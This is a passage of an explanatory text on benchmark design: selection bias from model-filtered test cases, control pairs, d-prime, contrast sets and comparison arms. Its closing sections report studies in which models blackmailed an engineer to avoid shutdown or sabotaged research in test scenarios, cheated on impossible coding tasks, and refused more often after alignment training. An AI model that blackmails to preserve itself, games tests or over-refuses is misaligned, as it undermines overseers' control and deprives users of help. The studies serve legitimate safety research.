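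Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A developer could top the ranking with a model that makes different mistakes from the model used to filter the cases, but no fewer. The filter also removes cases that test skills the filtering model has mastered, so a new model that lacks those skills loses no points. They also pointed out that any imperfect model would look terrible on a test made entirely of its own errors.

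In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with 18 models and four existing tests. For each model in turn, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations and removed the examples the classifiers could answer. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

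Filtering a test with a model usually hurt that model most. When Phang and colleagues used each model as the filter, all but the weakest fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. The choice of filter also changed the order of the other models. Some of that instability is noise, because a strong filter pushes every score towards the level of guessing, where a few answers can reorder the ranking.

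Stronger filters left a higher proportion of examples on which the human labellers had disagreed. These examples might be subtle, ambiguous or mislabelled. For example, suppose that 10 of the charity researcher's 200 files are real departure cases and four others have wrong keys, and that the model disagrees with the key on all 14. Files with wrong keys would then make up 2% of the set but 29% of the failures.

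### How recent benchmarks handle it

Filtering is still common, and test makers deal with the bias in different ways. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tried to clean up a bank of 11,990 multiple-choice questions for Ukrainian judges, many of which a model could answer from the options alone. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the four options without the question, in eight random orders, and removed every item it got right at least five times, which left 8,128 items.

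Without seeing the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on the items the filter kept, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. The filter had kept items where the option Haiku tended to choose happened to be wrong, so the set seemed clean mainly when tested with Haiku. Models that tended to pick the same options as Haiku also tended to lose more points from the filtering. The correlation was 0.89 across twelve models, but 0.58 without one that answered "A" to nearly everything.

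Ovcharov therefore treats Haiku's score as a result of the selection and draws conclusions only from models that weren't used to select the cases. For the charity researcher, this means that giving a model the options without the situation, as suggested earlier, shows only whether that model can pick the right answer from the options alone. Even if it can't, a stronger model might.

Another approach is to filter against several models at once. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) began with 599 accounting tasks on which leading models scored too high to separate. The tasks belonged to fictional companies, and the team kept the ten companies whose 16 hardest tasks had the lowest average score across Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Averaging over three models and many tasks makes the selection depend less on one model scoring low by chance.

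But Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also appear in the final ranking of nine models. Opus came fourth with 48.0%, 3.7 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, so a selection effect of 4 points would account for the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol may have inherited some weaknesses from GPT-5.5, which would narrow the gap instead. After filtering, Benchek and colleagues had independent experts solve 20 of the tasks from scratch. The experts disagreed with the key on only one, which suggests that the filter had not mainly selected tasks with faulty keys.

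*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, may have the opposite bias. Its filter keeps harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer, which could inflate those families' scores. The designers check for this by comparing the filtering models with other versions from the same family, and the five families with three outside models. The comparison within a family is more convincing, because an outside model that scores lower might simply be less safe.

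### Remedies and their costs

The remedy that adds the fewest runs is to choose the cases with one set of runs and measure the result with another. If the charity researcher runs 200 files 20 times each to find ten departure cases, selection takes 4,000 runs. A fresh baseline on those ten cases takes another 200, an increase of 5%. The taught arm needs its own runs either way.

It is hard to leave the list of cases unchanged after running the fresh baseline. If the researcher drops two of the ten cases as "not really departures" because the model did well on them, the fresh runs have been used to select cases, and the remaining eight need another baseline.

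Shuffling the labels tests the whole procedure. The researcher pools each case's runs from both arms, randomly reassigns the runs between them, and repeats the selection and the analysis. If the guide still appears to work, the procedure is creating the gain. In the opening example, the guide would still appear to add roughly 70 points. The check requires taught runs on every candidate case, including those the filter would reject, because the researcher can't repeat the selection without them. It adds little to a simple comparison that uses a fresh baseline, but is more useful when the procedure has several steps, as the policies for withholding skills did. Neither precaution can detect a wrong key or a hidden requirement.

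Selecting cases against several models makes a ranking fairer, as Phang and colleagues suggest, but they warn that it takes much more computing and doesn't stop contentious examples from accumulating. It could easily make that problem worse. In the earlier example of 14 failures, if two other models each had an independent 40% chance of failing each real departure but always disagreed with a wrong key, keeping only the cases that all three models fail would leave, on average, between one and two real departures and all four wrong keys. About 71% of the test would then be faulty. Researchers don't need this filter to find out whether a guide helps one particular model. If they want to rank models, they can leave the models used for filtering out of the ranking or report them separately.

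The most thorough remedy is to choose cases by the reason for the expert's decision rather than by the model's answers. Before anyone runs the model, practitioners mark the files in which one particular fact, such as a notice clause in a grant agreement, overrode general caution. Because no run influenced the choice, regression to the mean can't arise, and wrong answer keys are no more likely in the test than in the original files.

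The drawback is that the model will already get some of these cases right. If it fails only one in 20, the practitioners would have to mark at least 120 or so files to supply the six changed answers that the paired test needs. A reasonable compromise is to choose cases by the reason for including them before finding the model's defaults, then report the result both for all the marked cases and for those where the default differs from the practitioners' answer.

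### A selection rule that allows for saturation

In *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to choose cases from a pool where the strongest models were often at the ceiling. They wanted tasks on which a skill helps strong models but not weak ones, to study why. They ran seven models in three tiers (frontier, moderate and weak) on 607 tasks, with and without skills.

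The rule keeps a task if the skill raises the frontier tier's average by at least 10 points, and by at least 10 points more than it raises the weak tier's. This criterion alone would reject every task that frontier models had mastered, since a tier that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points. For those tasks, the rule uses the moderate tier's gain instead. It also drops tasks on which the weak tier scores 80% or more with the skill, because they leave little room for improvement. The rule sensibly keeps the ceiling from hiding useful skills, and it left 103 tasks.

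Yang and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and arm only once, which is a weakness. On all 607 tasks, skills gave every model a small gain, with no clear pattern across model tiers. On the 103 chosen tasks, frontier models gained 29.2 points and weak models gained 1.2, but those tasks were selected for that contrast.

Chance could account for much of the apparent effect of the skills. If the skills did nothing, and two frontier models passed each run 70% of the time while three weak ones passed 30%, about a quarter of the tasks would meet the main selection condition by luck. On those tasks, the frontier models would appear to gain 58 points and the weak ones to lose 6. Real results are probably less erratic, since a given model nearly always passes or nearly always fails many of the tasks.

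A later experiment in the study provides a partial check, because the team ran the original skills again on the 103 tasks. Gemma-4-E4B, the weakest model, scored 2.9% with them the first time and 10.4% the second. The other two weak models' scores hardly changed, and a change in the service that ran Gemma could also explain its rise. The rise still matters for one of the main results. When a stronger model rewrote the skills, Gemma scored 17.0%, a gain of 14.1 points over its first score but only 6.6 over its second.

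The later experiment is more reliable because both versions of it ran after the selection was over. Each of seven models rewrote its own skills over five rounds, with and without a set of instructions on how to adapt them. Final scores were higher with the instructions for all seven models, by 2.0 to 5.1 points. The coin-toss test gives p = 0.016 for this result, but that overstates the evidence because all the models worked on the same 103 tasks.

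## Controls that show the model learned judgement

Suppose the charity researcher now has ten departure cases with sound answer keys and a fresh baseline, and the guide raises the model's agreement with the experts from 10% to 80%. The model may have learned when to ring a funder at once. But it may have learned only to ring the funder every time, or to recommend the opposite of its usual advice. With either habit, it would pass all ten cases, because its usual advice is wrong in all of them.

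### One changed fact

Control cases, in which the default is right, separate judgement from habit. The unreconciled spreadsheet is a rather loose control for the misspent grant. The two stories have so little in common that a model could pass both by ringing the funder whenever a case mentions a grant. A closer control keeps the story and changes one fact. The departure case might read:

> A charity has spent £3,000 of a youth-work grant on office laptops. The funder doesn't know. The full figures will take three weeks. What should the director do first?

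And the control:

> A charity has spent £3,000 of a youth-work grant on office laptops. The funder agreed to this by email in March. The full figures will take three weeks. What should the director do first?

In the first case, the practitioners would call the funder that day. In the second, the funder already knows, so the director can finish the figures and report them as usual.

A control needs the same checks as a departure case. Several practitioners should choose the default without seeing the key, and the base model should choose it in nearly every run. Control scores start near the ceiling by design, so they can't show an improvement, but they can show a large decline.

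The deciding fact should vary from pair to pair. If every control mentions an email from the funder, the model can pass by looking for the email. In other pairs, the charity might have planned the purchase but not made it, or the grant agreement might say that changes under £5,000 belong in the annual report. Some controls should also sound more alarming than their partners, so that the model can't infer the answer from the tone.

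The researcher needs more controls than departure cases. If departure cases are 5% of charities' questions, as in the earlier example, a fall of 3.7 points on the other 95% would cancel the guide's gain. The researcher would need about 80 controls with no errors to be 95% confident that the taught model gets fewer than 3.7% of controls wrong. But close controls are probably harder than everyday questions, so one or two errors on them don't necessarily mean the guide does harm overall.

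### Telling the cases apart

A model that always recommends calling the funder is easy to spot because it fails every control. A partial shift is harder to interpret. Suppose the guide raises the share of replies that recommend an immediate call from 30% to 80% on departure cases, and from 5% to 39% on controls. The model now follows the experts far more often on departure cases, but it also recommends many more unnecessary calls.

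Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, has a measure for this called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

A hit is a departure case on which the model follows the experts. A false alarm is a control on which it wrongly departs from the default. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

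The formula assumes that each case gives the model a stronger or weaker indication that the usual advice doesn't fit, and that the model departs from that advice when the indication passes some threshold. The strengths of these indications form one bell curve for departure cases and another for controls, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks. Lowering the threshold raises the departure rate for both kinds of case but doesn't change d′.

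| Follows the experts on departure cases | Wrongly departs on controls | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 30% | 5% | 1.1 |
| 80% | 39% | 1.1 |

The last two rows show the example above. Agreement with the experts rose by 50 points only because the model became more likely to recommend a call. It was no better at telling the two kinds of case apart.

A language model has no literal threshold, and the two curves may not have equal spreads, so the researcher should report the hit and false-alarm rates alongside d′. Small tests also give imprecise values of d′. With ten cases of each kind, 8 hits and 1 false alarm give a d′ of about 2.1 with a standard error of about 0.7, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 3.5. Forty cases of each kind would halve the standard error.

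The ceiling comes back if the model gets everything right, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. A perfect result then gives a d′ of 3.4 with ten cases of each kind and 4.0 with twenty, a difference due entirely to the length of the test.

### Contrast sets

Researchers were building tests from small edits before people asked chatbots for advice. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, did this for ten existing tests of language and image understanding. Specialists, mostly the people who had made the original tests, changed a few words or a picture in ways that usually changed the right answer. For example, an astronaut "followed a normal progression once she was picked" in one sentence and "before she was picked" in the other, which reverses the order of events.

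An original question and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model counts as consistent on a set only if it gets every question in it right. On film reviews, BERT classified 93.8% of the original test and 84.2% of the edited reviews correctly, and it was consistent on 77.8% of sets. On questions about pairs of photographs, another model's accuracy fell from 76.4% on the original questions to 61.1% on the edited ones, and it was consistent on only 30.1% of sets.

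All-or-nothing scoring explains some of that last drop. The photograph sets had about three questions each, and independent errors at those rates would give a consistency of about 29%. Pairs of charity cases are easier to interpret, because a model that always recommends a call, or never does, gets 50% of the individual cases right and none of the pairs.

A grammar task gave one of the lowest consistencies, 17.3%. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs with "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs with "demanded". The model almost always made the same choice in both versions, apparently because of the words just before the phrase. It had scored 95.7% on a standard grammar test, which rarely includes both sentences of such a pair.

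The models might have scored lower on the edited questions because those questions were harder. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four of the tests by answering questions that other members of the team had edited. Their own scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, and on three of the four tests the models' scores fell much more. The charity researcher can run the same check with a practitioner who didn't write the pairs.

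Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, because that would introduce the same bias as filtering cases with one model. A charity researcher has to measure the model's default at some point, but can first write both halves of each pair from the practitioners' reasons. The work is manageable, since most of Gardner and colleagues' edits took one to three minutes each, although the grammar examples took about 15.

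They also point out that a contrast set can show that a model ignores a fact that matters, but even a perfect score doesn't show that the model would notice every such fact, because nobody can write every possible edit. A model that passes the laptop pair may still overlook a 48-hour notice clause.

### Pairs of patients

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied paired cases to medical diagnosis on a much larger scale in *MedEinst*, which has 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. It is named after the Einstellung effect, the psychological tendency to stick with a familiar solution when the problem calls for another.

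In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. Relatives of his have had a collapsed lung. In the control, he has had one himself, and the right diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the other version, which Chen and colleagues call the trap, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein. The right diagnosis is now a clot in the lung, but the baseline model again diagnosed a collapsed lung.

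To make the pairs, the team started with 226,814 patients from an existing dataset and kept those for whom the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable. A language model wrote each patient's details as a narrative, identified the facts that favoured the first diagnosis, and replaced them with facts that favoured the second. At least two of three other models had to agree that the new version pointed to the second diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% acceptable.

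The main measure is the bias trap rate:

trap rate = pairs with the control right and the same diagnosis repeated on the trap / pairs with the control right

Restricting the calculation to pairs with the control right is sensible, because a model that can't recognise a collapsed lung hasn't fallen into a trap when it gets the second case wrong. But the rate leaves out what happens when the model avoids repeating itself. It might give the right diagnosis or a third, wrong one. The published figures allow a fuller breakdown:

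| System | Controls right | Then right on the trap | Then repeats the first diagnosis | Then gives another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Lingshu-7B | 15% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

The last three columns are shares of the pairs on which the system got the control right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a lower trap rate than GPT-5, but on pairs where they had solved the control, the two were equally likely to solve the trap. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, has the lowest trap rate of the 15 models that Chen and colleagues tested individually, largely because it often gave a third diagnosis. The breakdown gives only mixed support to Chen and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models are more vulnerable because they hold more firmly to familiar patterns.

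The same problem affects the proposed remedy, ECR-Agent, which makes a model check the evidence for each candidate diagnosis. It raised the share of pairs in which Qwen3-32B got both cases right from 11.9% to 24.2%. Most of this gain came from the controls, where the share solved rose from 40% to 69%. Among pairs where the model got the control right, its success rate on the trap rose only from 29% to 35%.

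These controls are also much harder than the ones a charity researcher would want. Even GPT-5 missed nearly half of them, perhaps because the team had selected patients with two almost equally likely diagnoses. A low score on the traps is difficult to interpret when the default is so often wrong on the controls. There is also no human score for comparison, because the physicians judged whether the pairs were sound and didn't diagnose the patients. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

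Chen and colleagues also examined how the reasoning went wrong. In more than a third of GPT-5's errors, the changed fact never appeared in its reasoning. In the charity test, a grader can likewise record whether each reply mentions the funder's email. Overlooking the email is a different weakness from mentioning it and still recommending an urgent call.

### What each comparison arm rules out

Control cases can show that the taught model distinguishes between situations, but they can't show what taught it to. The guide makes the prompt longer, tells the model that experts are involved, and draws its attention to funders. Any of these might have changed the advice without the practitioners' reasoning. The researcher can test such explanations by running the same cases in further arms:

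| Arm | Added to the prompt | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No teaching | Nothing | The model gives this advice anyway |
| Generic instruction | A request to think carefully and look for unusual facts | Any encouragement to think would have worked |
| Unrelated expert text | The same practitioners' advice on recruiting volunteers, at the same length as the guide | A long prompt in an expert's voice would have worked |
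| Bare rule | "If a charity spends grant money outside its agreed purpose, telephone the funder the same day" | The model needed the instruction but not the reasons |
| Full guide | The rule with its reasons and examples | |

The unrelated text should come from the same practitioners, so that its tone and quality match the guide's. The researcher has to read it closely for overlap with the guide, because advice such as "tell a volunteer about a problem straight away" would teach the model part of the same lesson.

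The comparison with the bare rule is the most informative about judgement. The laptops were outside the grant's original purpose in both versions of the case, so a model that applies the rule literally will recommend a call in both. The guide might explain that funders mind hearing about a problem late because they have to answer to their own trustees. That reason doesn't apply if the funder approved the purchase in March, but it does apply if a charity expects to miss the deadline for its audited accounts, which the rule doesn't cover. The two arms should therefore differ most on the controls and on cases outside the rule's wording. The researcher can also use the bare-rule arm to detect a scoring requirement that models would otherwise learn only from the guide, by including that requirement in the rule.

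Comparing the guide with the bare rule takes far more cases than comparing it with no teaching. If the guide raises agreement from 10% with no teaching to 80%, without making any right answers wrong, nine departure cases will yield six changed answers on average. But if the bare rule already achieves 60%, and the guide changes 25% of the answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, the researcher needs roughly 60 departure cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

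The extra control arms don't require a stricter significance threshold if the researcher claims success only when the guide beats every one of them. The Bonferroni correction guards against claiming success from one lucky result among several comparisons, which can't happen here because a single failed comparison defeats the claim.

### Reading the pattern

Suppose the untaught model follows the experts on 10% of departure cases and wrongly departs on 5% of controls. The results of the other arms would then support different conclusions:

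| Result | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|
| With the guide, 80% on departure cases and 80% wrong departures on controls | The model learned a habit, and the guide probably makes everyday advice worse |
| With the guide, 80% and 10%, and the generic instruction does as well | The model could already reach the experts' answer if asked to think harder |
| With the guide, 80% and 10%, and the unrelated text does as well | Something about long or expert-sounding prompts changed the advice |
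| With the guide, 80% and 10%, and the bare rule does as well | The model needed one piece of information, and the reasons made no measurable difference on these cases |
| With the guide, 80% and 10%, and every other arm does clearly worse | The guide's reasons or examples helped the model tell the cases apart |
| About 10% and 5% in every arm | The guide had little effect, although there was room for one |
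| About 100% and 0% in every arm | The cases can't show whether the guide works |

The fourth result may still be good news for charities, who could use one sentence instead of a long guide, but it isn't evidence of improved judgement. The sixth result is also useful because, with 60 departure cases and 90 points of headroom, a guide that substantially improved the advice would almost certainly have raised the score.

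Even the fifth result doesn't show how widely the lesson applies. If the guide contains three worked examples about grants, a model could judge new grant cases well by comparing them with those examples and still give poor advice about anything else.

### How far the test is from the teaching

A test case can differ from the teaching in its setting, in the lesson it needs, or in both. A case about another misspent grant has nearly the same setting and needs the same lesson. The case about late audited accounts needs the same lesson in a new setting. A case about a builder who discovers that the wrong beam has gone into a client's roof has an even more distant setting, although prompt disclosure may again be right. A case about whether to merge two charities is close in setting but needs a different lesson, so the guide may not help.

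The researcher should measure the model's default behaviour separately at each distance from the training cases. A model may already tell the builder to ring the client at once, in which case a flat score on such cases would not be evidence against transfer. A large gain on misspent grants may only reflect how much room for improvement those cases had.

Developers face the same problem when they train models to behave well, because training can cover only a small part of the situations a model will encounter in use.

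### Training on the test and training on advice

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes took drastic action to protect themselves or their goals, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Three tests measured this with scenarios, known as honeypots, that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them on average.

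The team trained the model on scenarios much like the test. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept only those in which it behaved well. Training on these transcripts, about 30 million tokens (word fragments) in all, lowered the rate of misbehaviour to 15%, but most of the misbehaviour remained.

The team then produced new answers by giving the assistant extra instructions encouraging it to consider honesty, rules and human oversight. They removed those instructions before training the model on the answers. In the new answers, the assistant more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, whereas in the earlier ones it often just ignored that option. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The results were similar when the team repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, so the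 amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

Good conduct alone removed about a third of the misbehaviour, and good conduct with reasons removed about 86%. This is close to a comparison between the bare rule and the full guide, but the extra instructions may also have improved the answers in other ways, so the reasons may not account for the whole difference.

In the next dataset, which was less similar to the test, a user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. One user, who is responsible for a power grid's security, wants to let automatic defences cut off more of the network without human approval. The assistant takes the problem seriously, suggests ways to speed up approval, and lets the people responsible for the grid decide how much the defences can cut off without approval.

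| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, enlarged | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data matched the results of the enlarged set with about one twenty-eighth of the text. This depended on the final step of preparing the data, in which a model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, little better than with no added training, so dilemmas and reasonable advice were evidently not enough on their own.

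The last two rows of the table are tied on the honeypots, and with only about 1% of misbehaviour left, the test could hardly have separated them. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also ran an automated audit, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour and which none of the datasets imitated. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure. Training on test-like scenarios had lowered the honeypot score without reducing misbehaviour on the audit, which made the honeypots less useful as a warning of wider misbehaviour.

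Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero after Anthropic trained it on the test-like scenarios. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic had not trained on those scenarios. These models differ in many other ways, so the experiments with Sonnet 4 are better evidence about the cause.

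The advice data was not entirely independent of the test, because the team generated the dilemmas by giving a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asking which principles in the constitution were relevant. The setting was new, but the lesson was deliberately close to the one the honeypots required. The trained model transferred a way of reasoning from a person's dilemma to its own, which is roughly what the charity researcher hopes for with the late accounts.

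In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behaved well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The training material contained no requests for help with such dilemmas. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The test measured only blackmail, so the 65% starting rate isn't comparable with the 22%.

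Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 0% on the honeypots, a perfect safety score. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this describes its performance on their current tests and doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in all situations, a limitation common to perfect safety scores. Honeypots also need controls, because a model that had only learned never to act on its own initiative would pass them all. A suitable control might be a scenario in which the assistant discovers a real safety fault and should report it to its supervisor, even though this will delay the project.

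### From health advice to coding

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI studied transfer to situations less like the training data. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a model's replies a high reward. Their conversations covered 12 subjects, such as health, law and engineering, and they rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. These conversations made up 5% of the training. A baseline model received the same amount of training on standard material alone.

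On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607, with both averages well away from the top and bottom of the scale. The trained model also beat the baseline on 44 of 53 tests that the team had built or collected separately, by 9.1 points on average. Thirty of the 53 tests showed a statistically significant improvement, and three showed a significant decline.

A harder test of transfer used only conversations about health in the special 5%. The resulting model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. In one of them, a model faces a programming task that it cannot honestly complete, and the score reflects how often it avoids cheating. The table sets two of these results beside those from Anthropic, with all scores expressed as the rate of good behaviour:

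| Teaching | Test | Main difference | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios like the test, behaviour only | Honeypots | Details of the story | 78% | 85% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | Honeypots | The user faces the dilemma, not the AI | 78% | About 99% |
| Documents and stories about good AI conduct | Blackmail scenario | No similar scenario in the teaching | 35% | 81% |
| Health conversations | Impossible programming tasks | Subject and kind of temptation | 13.6% | 40.0% |
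| Health conversations | Questions about an AI's values | Subject | 94.0% | 98.3% |

The last two rows come from the same trained model. It gained 26.4 points on programming, which was 31% of the headroom, and 4.3 points on questions about values, which was 72%. Point gains are therefore a poor guide to how well a lesson generalized, unless the starting scores were similar.

Jagadeesh and colleagues are unsure how distant the tests are. Avoiding a false medical claim and refusing to fake a programming result look very different, but both may depend on the same tendency towards honesty. They regard this as part of their hypothesis that if a few broad traits underlie many kinds of behaviour, training one of them should improve results on many tests. Similarly, a model trained on a charity guide might become more candid in general without learning anything about funders. Cases about money that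 don't depend on candour would help distinguish general candour from knowledge of funders.

The team also trained a comparison model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement over the baseline on ten representative tests, while the original training improved results on seven. The conversations alone therefore don't explain the gains. This comparison serves the same purpose as the generic instruction in the charity test, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the detailed marking criteria for each conversation.

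A model can avoid giving bad advice by refusing to answer, so a higher score may not show better judgement. On the alignment tests, the trained model refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. Refusals also rose in everyday conversations, which served as a control, from 1.5% to 2.7%. On questions that both models answered, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.11 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, so refusals don't explain most of the improvement. On a test of scheming, however, the gain on these questions was only 0.002.

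On a test about users who rely on the model emotionally, the trained model scored a perfect 1.000, up from 0.825, while its refusals rose from 7% to 40%. It also scored 1.000 on the questions that both models answered, so its replies had improved too. But some of the users it refused may have needed a sympathetic answer, and the score doesn't show how many refusals were right. Measuring that would require matching conversations in which the user's reliance is harmless and a refusal counts as a mistake.
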